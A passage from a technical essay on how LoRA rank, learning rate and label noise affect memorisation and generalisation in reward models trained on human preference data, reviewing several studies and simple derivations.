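| 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| 8 | 55.5% | 28.0% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 37.8% | 70.7% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 47.0% | 96.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 59.3% | 100% |

The first two columns show results for ordinary training. The last column shows results when Xu and colleagues shifted training towards tokens that the model still gave a probability below one half. At rank 64, this raised exact recall from 59.3% to 100% with no extra parameters. The base model also matters a great deal. Ordinary training at rank 32 gave nearly perfect recall on Qwen but less than half on Llama. Rank affects how much a model memorises, but rank alone does not predict the amount.

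Preference labels are much easier to store than phone numbers. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits and a label contains one, and the model has to get every digit of the number right. A rank too low to memorise the phone book may therefore be more than enough to memorise the labels of a preference dataset.

### Recognising and copying training text

Another way to measure memorisation is membership inference, which means trying to work out from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training set. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on about 3,000 short medical texts. The test compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original model. The score is the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing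 and 1 is perfect detection.

A rank-1 adapter on the value matrices left more trace of the training texts than a rank-4 adapter on the query matrices, which had four times as many parameters. The value adapters scored 0.80 at rank 1 and 0.83 at rank 4, while the query adapters scored 0.68 and 0.72. With adapters on all the attention matrices, the score rose with rank until about rank 50 and then levelled off.

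The training set had about 110,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it contained at most 1.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 52 million parameters of the rank-50 adapter could hold over 100 million bits. Savine rejected the idea that the adapter had outgrown the data, because it had far fewer parameters than the 558 million numbers obtained by multiplying the training tokens by the length of their internal vectors. But those vectors are how the model represents tokens, and the tokens themselves carry much less information. More rank may have stopped helping because there was nothing left to store, or because three epochs were too few to store more. Savine prefers a third explanation, that useful updates to these matrices are inherently low-rank.

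*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports the largest differences between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Wang and Li trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs, generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. After full fine-tuning on papers that each appeared 20 times, the smallest model's rate of paraphrased copying passed 50%. With LoRA at rank 16, the rates stayed close to zero for every model size and number of repeats. Full fine-tuning did slightly better on the task.

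One weakness of the comparison is that Wang and Li give a single learning rate, 0.0002, for all methods. Thinking Machines Lab reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. A shared rate therefore makes full fine-tuning much more aggressive than LoRA, which may explain some of the difference in copying. The difference is so large that the learning rate probably doesn't explain all of it, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of trainable capacity.

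Wang and Li also varied LoRA's settings. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they doubled the scaling constant $\alpha$ at the same rank. Scores on test data fell, and a few generated texts became very similar to training texts. On GPT-2, they tried six combinations of rank, $\alpha$ and dropout. Rank 4 with $\alpha = 16$ produced outputs closer to the training data on average than any other combination, including rank 32 with $\alpha = 32$. The differences are small, but rank 4 had the larger scaling factor ($\alpha/r = 4$, against 1 for rank 32), so comparisons of rank also need to account for scaling.

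### A rank sweep on preference data

All of these results concern topic labels or the text itself. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) provides a more direct test. The task is to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, given something that person had written. The model, Sentence-T5-XL, turns each text into a vector, and a statement's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the person's own text. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two scores, so the model is effectively a reward model.

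Language models wrote the training data. In each training triplet, a first text states an opinion, a second expresses the same opinion in different words, and a third keeps most of the original wording but takes the opposite side. The model has to prefer the second to the third. For the test, Blair and colleagues used real votes and ratings from 11 online discussions and surveys. Before any training the model ranked 65.2% of the test cases correctly. They then trained adapters of five different ranks on 750 triplets for 46 steps:

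| Rank | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 67.6% |
| 8 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 68.7% |
| 32 | 67.1% |
| 64 | 63.8% |

Training at rank 64 gave a worse result than no training. The comparison used only one run per rank. Five runs at rank 16 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the difference between ranks 8 and 16 may be noise, but the fall of almost five points from rank 16 to rank 64 is unlikely to be.

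Blair and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the higher ranks having more free parameters than the data can constrain. They write that the extra parameters start to overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. This overwriting may well happen, since accuracy dropped below its starting point. But an excess of parameters alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell at the higher ranks and not at rank 4, where a single adapted matrix already has thousands of degrees of freedom and there are only 750 binary labels.

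Whether the rank-64 adapter memorised its triplets is unknown, because the sweep reports only test accuracy, but there are reasons to doubt it. At 16 triplets per step, 46 steps cover 736 triplets, slightly less than one pass through the data. The model therefore saw each triplet at most once and had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. In another experiment, Blair and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected texts in a random half of the triplets, so that the labels carried no information and the model could fit them only by memorising them. After one pass at rank 16, accuracy was 65.6%, about the same as before training. They did not repeat this at rank 64, where it would have been more informative.

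Test accuracy can also fall without any memorisation. In the training triplets, the wrong answer is always the text whose wording is similar to the anchor's. A model that learns this too thoroughly will start to penalise similar wording itself, but in real discussions people who agree often do use similar words. Blair and colleagues stop training early for this reason. A rank-64 adapter that had learned this too thoroughly would rank new synthetic triplets very well and real votes badly. Accuracy on unseen synthetic triplets would reveal this, but the rank sweep does not include it.

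### Rank or step size?

The larger problem is that the model also took larger steps at higher ranks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. This happened because Blair and colleagues set $\alpha$ to three times the rank, which kept the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ at 3, and used the learning rate they had selected together with rank 16 throughout.

The first training step shows why. Write $s$ for the scaling factor. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random entries, so the first step changes only $B$. With Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, each entry of $B$ moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. The update to the weight matrix is then

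$$\Delta W = s\,BA = s\sum_{j=1}^{r} b_j a_j$$

where $b_j$ is column $j$ of $B$ and $a_j$ is row $j$ of $A$. All $r$ terms have the same expected value, so on average the first update is proportional to $\eta\, s\, r$. If $\alpha$ is the same at every rank, $s$ equals $\alpha/r$ and the rank cancels. If $s$ is the same at every rank, the average first update grows in proportion to the rank. For plain gradient descent with a fixed $s$ the result is the same.

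| Rank | $\alpha$ | Scaling factor | Average first update, relative to rank 16 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 67.6% |
| 8 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 68.7% |
| 32 | 96 | 3 | 2 | 67.1% |
| 64 | 192 | 3 | 4 | 63.8% |

Accuracy rises and then falls, as one would also expect from trying five learning rates at a single rank. The calculation covers only the first step, and later steps are harder to analyse, but a 46-step run has few of them. Cosine similarity adds to the risk of overshooting because the difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2. The gradient weight of a pair therefore never drops below 0.119, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep contributing to its updates.

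Blair and colleagues chose their main settings by searching over four learning rates, five training set sizes and the same five ranks as in the sweep. Rank 16 did best on validation data, even though the search included rank 64 with learning rates as low as a tenth of the one used in the sweep. A lower rate may still have closed most of the gap between the two ranks, but the paper doesn't report scores for the other combinations.

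However, the same search selected rank 64 when it used a different kind of triplet, in which the text that agrees with the original also shares its wording. It also selected 2,000 triplets and a tenth of the learning rate. Test accuracy was 67.0% over five runs, well above the untrained model. This can't be compared directly with the 63.8% because the triplets were different, but it shows that a rank-64 adapter can improve this model when the steps are small enough. Most likely, rank 16 was a reasonable choice here and the step size caused much of the collapse at rank 64.

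### Evidence that extra rank does no harm

Thinking Machines Lab avoided this problem in *LoRA Without Regret* by keeping $\alpha$ at 32 for all ranks and tuning the learning rate separately for each. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instructions and reasoning problems with written answers, using ranks from 1 to 512. The best learning rate was nearly the same across ranks, as the calculation above suggests. High-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones did too until the data exceeded their capacity, after which they learned more slowly.

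They also found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters. This result and Savine's results on query and value matrices show that an adapter's rank is a poor measure of its capacity unless one also knows which matrices it covers.

The results may not carry over to preference data, though. A written answer of several hundred tokens contains much more for the model to learn than a single preference label, and written answers are wrong far less often, so spare capacity is less likely to do harm. The lab's reinforcement-learning runs, mentioned in the first section, provide about as little information per example as preference labels do, but they show only that a low rank was sufficient, not whether a high rank does harm on noisy labels.

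A second rank sweep by Blair and colleagues bears on this more directly. They froze the language model and trained only a linear map from its vectors to a smaller space with $r$ dimensions, where a statement scores higher the closer it lies to the person's own text. They fitted one map per discussion to participants' real preferences and tested it on other participants. Accuracy rose from rank 1 to a plateau of 77.6% at rank 20. They tried ranks up to 100, with five runs each, and saw no collapse like the one with the adapters at rank 64.

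Replacing the linear map with a small neural network reduced accuracy to 73.5% on real preferences, and from 81.1% to 66.5% on the synthetic triplets with misleading wording. Blair and colleagues plausibly attribute this to overfitting, but they again report no training accuracy to confirm it. The kind of flexibility may matter more than the amount, because a higher-rank linear map can use more directions in the same set of features, while a neural network can combine those features nonlinearly to fit individual examples.

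Neither of their sweeps can show whether a higher rank makes a model memorise more preference labels, because that requires both training and held-out accuracy at every rank. Steele reports training accuracy by rank and finds a best rank of about 8 on AG News with 30% of the labels flipped, but those are topic labels on a small model. Thinking Machines Lab tuned each rank properly but did not train on preference pairs. A developer who finds that a rank-64 reward model generalises worse than a rank-16 one therefore cannot assume memorisation is the cause, and should first check whether a lower learning rate removes the difference.

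## When fitting every label does harm and when it does not

If a rank-64 reward model still generalises worse than a rank-16 one when both use tuned learning rates, it may have memorised labels that the smaller adapter could not fit. Some of those labels will be wrong. Fitting a wrong label makes the model rank that pair incorrectly, but it lowers accuracy on new pairs only if the error carries over to them.

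### Why preference labels are noisy

Preference labels disagree because raters misread, get tired and have different tastes, and because many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reward models for text summaries, measured this disagreement. Researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, and hired labellers agreed with researchers on 77%. Agreement between researchers was about 65% on the hardest pairs, which compared two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed, so some of the disagreement was probably avoidable. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

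Near-ties account for much of the disagreement between annotators in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Two groups judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better, with at least one expressing more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some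 raters miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Most of this "noise" is therefore real variation in what people want, which more careful rating would not remove.

Automated estimates vary far more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example, but a rater's choice depends partly on the alternative, so the model's prediction can conflict with a correct label. The percentages are therefore not error rates, and one near 50% may mean only that the model could not predict the labels.

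### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

Held-out labels come from the same raters as training labels and contain the same kinds of noise, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. Suppose a share $e$ of labels is wrong at random, and the model is right about the true preference with probability $a$. The model agrees with a held-out label in two cases: when both are right, with probability $a(1-e)$, and when both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. Its expected held-out accuracy is therefore

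$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e = 0.25$ and $a = 0.9$, that is $0.675 + 0.025$, or 70%. A perfect model would score 75%.

| Wrong labels | Held-out accuracy of a perfect model | Held-out accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time | Fall in held-out accuracy when true accuracy falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 25% | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
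| 40% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

A model that uses only general rules has the same accuracy ceiling on the training pairs, because no general rule can predict random labelling errors. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that reaches 100% training accuracy must have memorised about a quarter of the training labels. If it scores 70% on held-out pairs, it may still predict 90% of true preferences correctly, despite the 30-point gap between training and held-out accuracy.

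The last column implies that noisy held-out labels multiply every real difference in accuracy by $1-2e$, so at $e = 0.25$ a 3-point fall in held-out accuracy means a 6-point fall in true accuracy. Small drops therefore deserve attention if the held-out set is large enough to measure them. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 1.4 points.

The same rate of agreement between raters can imply different ceilings on accuracy. Suppose two raters each make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$ on every pair. They agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so an agreement rate of 73% implies that $e$ is 16% and the ceiling is 84%. Suppose instead that all raters agree on 46% of pairs and flip a coin on the other 54%. They again agree 73% of the time, but no model can predict the coin flips better than chance, so the ceiling is also 73%. Most datasets probably lie between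 these extremes. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for this difference with a condition on how clear people's preferences are, and derives sharper error bounds when they are clearer.

### How a model can absorb a wrong label

Benign overfitting means that a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on new data. It is possible when the model can fit the label of one example without changing its outputs on others very much.

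A linear reward model shows how this works. Suppose each pair's feature difference has a part that reflects the general preference and a private part that is random in $p$ dimensions. The general part gives every correctly labelled pair a margin of 1, so a pair with a wrong label has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 to reach 1. The smallest change in the weights that achieves this, using the private part alone, is $2\varepsilon_i/\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the private part of pair $i$. A new pair with private part $\varepsilon$ then changes its margin by

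$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_i\cdot\varepsilon}{\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2}$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this change is typically about $2/\sqrt{p}$. The changes from $k$ wrong labels point in random directions and partly cancel, which leaves a total of about $2\sqrt{k/p}$.

With 1,000 wrong labels and 4,000 dimensions, the disturbance is about 1, as large as the general margin, and the model would misrank around 16% of new pairs. With 400,000 dimensions, the disturbance is about 0.1, and the model would misrank almost none. The sketch ignores overlaps between training pairs, which matter when $p$ is not much larger than the number of pairs. But it shows that a wider model can sometimes tolerate wrong labels better because it has more private directions in which to store them.

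This result depended on three conditions: the general preference was strong, there were far more dimensions than wrong labels, and the features specific to each pair did not overlap with those of other pairs. Preference data can easily violate the last condition. If ten prompts ask for the same kind of poem, a wrong label on one of them will affect the other nine, however wide the model is.

### When noisy labels did cause harm

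In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) found both harmful and harmless overfitting in image classifiers. A ResNet18 network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, fitted all the training data without getting worse on validation data. A ResNet50 network trained on the much larger ImageNet for 500 epochs, instead of the usual 90, performed best midway through training and then got worse. ImageNet is known to contain mislabelled images and images that fit several labels.

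To test whether label noise was responsible, they corrupted 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Validation accuracy now rose and then dropped sharply as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the drop was steeper at higher noise levels. They then held the noise at 20% and varied the network's width by a factor of up to four. Accuracy at the best epoch barely changed, while accuracy at the end of training improved with width. The wider networks lost less accuracy from fitting the wrong labels, though they had not learned a better rule.

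Their theorem concerns a linear classifier for two overlapping clouds of points, with a fixed ratio $p/n$ of parameters to examples. With clean labels, the error of the fully trained classifier goes to zero as the dataset grows. With a fixed share of wrong labels, the error stays above a positive constant however large the dataset is. Stopping at a suitable point within the first pass through the data avoids this problem. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting under noise assumed that parameters outnumber examples by a factor that grows with the dataset, such as $n \log n$ parameters for $n$ examples.

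The rank-1 adapter from the first section has 3 million parameters, which exceeds $n \log n$ for 50,000 pairs (about 540,000). Preference fine-tuning looks safe by this count, but Wen and colleagues caution that the relation between parameters in a linear model and in a neural network is unclear. Many of an adapter's parameters may affect similar pairs in similar ways, and the benign case depends on directions that affect similar pairs differently.

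Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved a stronger negative result for data in a fixed number of dimensions. They considered functions that fit every noisy label exactly and are nearly as smooth as an exact fit allows, with smoothness meaning small derivatives. For a certain range of smoothness, the error of any such function stays above a positive constant as the dataset grows.

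The proof uses the fact that a smooth function which is wrong at one point must also be wrong in some neighbourhood around it. With more data, the volume of each neighbourhood shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the number of noisy points grows in proportion to $n$, so the total volume stays about the same. Rougher functions can fit the noise with narrower spikes, so the proof's lower bound on the error is weaker for them.

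The proof does not apply directly to reward models. It requires a loss of exactly zero on the training data, which the logistic loss never reaches, and it measures smoothness in a way that may not match what fine-tuning favours. Language models also represent text in thousands of dimensions, although preference data may vary along far fewer. Still, the result shows that a bias towards smooth solutions is not enough on its own to make overfitting harmless, though it is often given as the reason.

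Fitting every label can also do limited harm, which theorists call tempered overfitting. For example, a model that ranks each new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair fits its training data perfectly. If a quarter of the training labels are wrong, and similar pairs share the same true preference, the model also ranks a quarter of new pairs wrongly. Averaging over many similar pairs would rank almost all new pairs correctly.

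### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls at first, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit every training label, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, there is almost no flexibility in how the model can fit the labels, so fitting the wrong ones distorts its general rule. Label noise therefore makes the peak higher. A much larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that distorts the rule less.

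A similar pattern can appear within a single run. In some of Wen and colleagues' networks trained with 20% wrong labels, validation accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks came to fit the whole training set.

Raising the LoRA rank from 16 to 64 could therefore move a model up towards the peak or down the far side, and comparing only two ranks is not enough to tell which. Many preference runs may never get near the peak, because a single pass over the data with a small learning rate can leave most wrong labels unfitted at any rank.

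### Rare cases worth memorising

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorisation can be not just harmless but necessary for high accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types that together make up a substantial share of the whole. A training set will contain only one example of many of these types, and the model cannot distinguish such an example from a mistake. If it fits none of them, it will be less accurate on future examples of the types that were real.

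Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 training pairs are the only examples of their type. If the frequencies have a long tail, a type that appears once in 20,000 pairs will typically make up about one in 20,000 future pairs, so these types together account for around 10% of new data. Let $g$ be the model's accuracy on them if it uses only its general rules. If it memorises the single label for each type and applies it to later pairs of that type, its accuracy on them becomes $1-e$, and its overall accuracy changes by

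$$0.10 \times \big[(1-e) - g\big]$$

When 25% of the labels are wrong, memorisation raises held-out accuracy by 2.5 points if the general rule is no better than guessing on these types, but lowers it by 1 point if the rule is right 85% of the time.

For preference data, the argument for fitting rare labels is strongest when a rare type of prompt reverses the usual preference. For example, a model that has learned to favour detailed answers might see one request for output in an obscure file format, where any added explanation breaks the file. That label is worth fitting if similar requests will come up again. The argument is much weaker for a single rater's taste in comic verse, or for a new topic on which the usual preference for correct answers still holds. A random guess between two responses is also right half the time, which is more often than a guess among many classes.

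Feldman's argument is in tension with benign overfitting. Memorising a label can help only if it changes how the model ranks similar pairs, but that change does harm if the label is wrong. A single label does not provide enough information to determine whether it is wrong.

### Preference losses under noise

Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* extends their theory of DPO to wrong labels. The result also covers IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. It assumes two groups of prompts with opposite preferences, such as statements that do and do not fit a certain personality. Each group forms a cluster in the model's internal representation, and each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$.

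The equation from the first section explains why this noise does little damage early on. All training pairs still have about the same weight, so the correct and wrong labels on similar pairs partly cancel and leave a net push on a new pair's margin proportional to

$$(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon = 1 - 2\epsilon$$

With 25% of labels wrong, the model learns in the right direction at half the speed it would with clean labels. For tight, well-separated clusters, the theorem guarantees an error close to zero up to a noise rate $\epsilon$ just below 50%, and this limit approaches 50% as the dataset grows. For looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That means four times as many pairs at 25% noise as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% noise, the labels contain no information and the expected error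 is one half.

Im and Li tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about two behaviours, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped in steps of five points. They averaged each result over ten runs. For "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two clusters were far apart, test accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level up to a fairly high noise rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", where the clusters were closer together, accuracy soon began to fall roughly linearly towards chance. Robustness to noise also depended on the starting model. The instruction-tuned version separated the clusters more widely and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was the least robust.

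The guarantee holds only for early training. Later, as the second section showed, the wrong labels that the model has not yet fitted dominate the gradient. Steele derives similar early and late phases for LoRA classifiers under simplifying assumptions. The adapter first learns the patterns that clean examples share, then begins to memorise wrong labels after a time proportional to $\log(1/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. By that formula, memorisation starts 2.5 times sooner with 40% wrong labels than with 10%.

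Reward models trained on ordinary preference data also degrade gradually as label noise increases. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained without added noise. It scored 75.7% when half the training labels were random and 53.2% when all were. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model's best RewardBench score declined steadily with 10% to 20% of labels flipped and fell to chance with 50% flipped.

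The two 50% figures represent different amounts of label noise. With two options, a random label is right about half the time, so randomising half the labels makes around a quarter of them wrong. Flipping half the labels makes half of them wrong, which removes all the information. *PaTaRM* attributes the collapse to an objective that has to fit contradictory labels, but no model could have learned the preference from those labels, whatever the objective.

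### A third of the labels changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how label noise affects the later use of a reward model. They used scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human raters, to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. In the clean version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the noisy version, it won with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Even a perfect copy of the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore match only 66.4% of the noisy labels.

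They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and scored the picks with the large model. With clean labels, the highest score gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training pairs. The same curve fitted well with noisy labels, explaining 95% of the variance for the smallest model, compared with 99% for clean labels. The gain therefore kept the same kind of growth, though noise may still have reduced its size.

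Two features of the set-up made the noise easier to tolerate. Bradley-Terry sampling puts most of the changed labels on near-ties. A pair gets the "wrong" label 47.5% of the time if its scores differ by 0.1, but 5% of the time if they differ by 3. Each model also trained on every pair only once, which left little opportunity to memorise individual labels. The study shows that reward models can learn a useful preference from very noisy labels, but it did not test the effect of training them until they fit every label.

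### What real fine-tuning changes

Im and Li's theory and experiments use one-word answers to statements that fall into two groups. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, and real prompts cover thousands of subjects with conflicting preferences. Developers sometimes train for several epochs, well past the early phase that the theorem covers.

The most important assumption, however, is that wrong labels are random. Pan and colleagues stress that the error rate $\rho(x)$ depends on the example, and show that the expected training loss is a mixture of the loss on the true label, with weight $1-\rho(x)$, and the loss on wrong labels, with weight $\rho(x)$. Their conclusion that training forces the model to memorise errors is too strong for binary preferences. As with the split votes in the second section, the best margin under the expected loss keeps the right sign whenever $\rho(x)$ is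 below one half. The model can memorise errors because each pair has a single fixed label. Where $\rho(x)$ is above one half, the model would learn the wrong preference even with unlimited data.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that errors of this kind are common. In two datasets, raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

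The ceiling formula also fails when label errors are systematic. If a quarter of the labels are wrong because raters reliably favour confident-sounding answers, a model can learn that habit as a general rule and predict the same kind of wrong labels on held-out pairs. Its held-out accuracy could then approach 100% even though it predicted the true preference for only about 75% of pairs. The model would have done this without memorising any labels, and held-out pairs labelled by the same raters would not reveal the problem.

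## Measuring memorisation pair by pair

A reward model that has learned its raters' habit of favouring confident-sounding answers can do well on both training and held-out pairs without memorising any labels. Another model may rank the same training pairs correctly because it has memorised their individual labels. Finding out which explanation applies to a particular pair requires knowing how the model would have ranked it if that pair had been left out of training.

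### Training with and without a pair

Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference that including a pair makes. The idea goes back to Feldman's work on rare cases, and Savine gives a general definition for any measure of performance. Applied to the probability of ranking pair $i$ correctly, it becomes

$$\text{CM}_i = \text{average of } \sigma(m_i) \text{ when } i \in S \;-\; \text{average of } \sigma(m_i) \text{ when } i \notin S$$

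Here $S$ is a random subset of the data that a model trains on, and $m_i$ is the margin that the trained model gives pair $i$. The averages are over many subsets and the randomness of training.

Suppose models give the correct ranking of a pair an average probability of 0.95 when they trained on that pair and 0.40 when they did not. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.55. Models that did not train on the pair slightly favour the wrong response, so the correct ranking depends on having seen it. A second pair might score 0.97 and 0.93, a difference of only 0.04, because models can learn the same preference from other pairs. The two pairs look almost identical if we only measure models that trained on them.

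The difference does not show how well the models rank a pair. A pair at 0.55 and 0.51 also scores 0.04, although the models have learned almost nothing about it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse the two averages as well as their difference.

Retraining a model without each pair in turn would take 57,900 runs for the smaller dataset. Training on random subsets needs far fewer runs, because each run provides a measurement for every pair. If each run leaves out a different fifth of the data, 25 runs can give every pair 20 measurements from models trained on it and five from models that weren't.

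The size of the margins also affects counterfactual memorisation. If a pair has a margin of 0.5 in every model that trained on it and −0.5 in every other model, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.24. Multiplying all the margins by four raises that to 0.76 without changing any ranking. Counting correct rankings instead of averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but with five held-out runs, the share of correct rankings can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

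### Twenty-five reward models

Verhoeven and colleagues applied this method to two datasets. In PRISM, 1,396 people from 38 countries talked to chat models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The responses in the first turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 models. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses, all from one Llama model. The study used about 770 of the Community Alignment participants, all writing in English from India or the United States.

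Each reward model was Llama-3.2-1B with rank-32 adapters on all the projection matrices, which gave it 22.5 million trainable parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, its adapters could store nearly 800 times as many bits as there are labels in PRISM. Each of the 25 runs left out all the pairs from a fifth of the users, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from some of their pairs and apply them to the rest.

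Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three epochs. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as expected when a model is trained again on pairs it has already partly memorised.

Held-out accuracy therefore fell in absolute terms while the fit to the training pairs improved. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, these falls of 2 and 3 points would correspond to falls of 4 and 6 points in true accuracy, by the formula from the last section. Each PRISM run held out around 11,600 pairs, so the falls are probably too large to be sampling noise, even though pairs from the same user are not independent.

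Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained past the best point, following earlier research on memorisation. All their measurements come from the three-epoch models, so the results do not show how much the models had already memorised after one epoch, or which memorised pairs, if any, caused the later fall in held-out accuracy.

### What the reward models memorised

The models were likely to rank most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, and few pairs were strongly memorised. To find out what distinguished those few, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, including its length, politeness and emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information about users and chat models, then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from the differences between its two responses. They used SHAP values, which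 divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, to see which features mattered. The network explained 39% of the variance in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

The models ranked training pairs more confidently when the user's preference was clearer. On pairs they had not trained on, a clear preference helped very little except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation and argue that an ideal reward model would memorise the close calls and learn general rules for the obvious cases.

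I'm not convinced that memorising near-ties would be better, because labels are least reliable when two responses are nearly equal. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, near-ties got the wrong label almost half the time, so memorising them would mostly mean memorising noise. The failure on obvious cases is more worrying, because people had strong preferences that the models could not predict.

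The training set-up may also have created part of this pattern. For PRISM, the loss included an extra term of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how far apart the user's two scores were. The term comes from the Llama 2 recipe, which subtracts it from the model's margin, so clear preferences need a larger margin to reach the same loss. The formula in the paper adds the term instead, which would have the opposite effect. If the code subtracts it, the loss pushed the models to fit clear preferences more strongly.

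For Community Alignment, which had no such term, the researchers estimated how clear a preference was from the choices of different users who saw the same responses. When two users disagree, the training set can contain the same pair with opposite labels. The reward model has no input that identifies the user, so it cannot fit both labels, whatever its capacity. These contested pairs will automatically show a poor training fit.

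The second finding is that, on PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chat models had written the two responses. The reward models favoured the style of certain chat models, largely the ones that users also favoured, and had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a less popular model's response. Favouring those styles has some value because better models write better answers on average. But it fails when a weaker model gives the better answer, and it may not carry over to chat models outside the dataset.

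On Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or choice of topics. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group. The result could also arise if these users had different or less consistent preferences and the data included too few of them to teach a general rule.

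In the third pattern, the models easily ranked unseen pairs in which the chosen response was longer or complied with the request. When people preferred a shorter response or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. A separate analysis extracted recurring features from the base Llama-3.2-1B model's representations of the responses. It supported this pattern for PRISM, where the most heavily memorised pairs typically had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

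The length rule is a shortcut and does not count as memorisation, because the models apply it to new pairs. They memorise the exceptions to it. Learning that one particular short answer was better lowers the training loss but apparently does little to help the model recognise other good short answers.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Each pair's held-out average comes from only five models. If the pair's probability typically varies by 0.2 between runs, the average has a standard error of 0.09. A difference of 0.55 would stand out, but 0.04 would be indistinguishable from zero. Patterns across thousands of pairs are more reliable than the value for any one pair.

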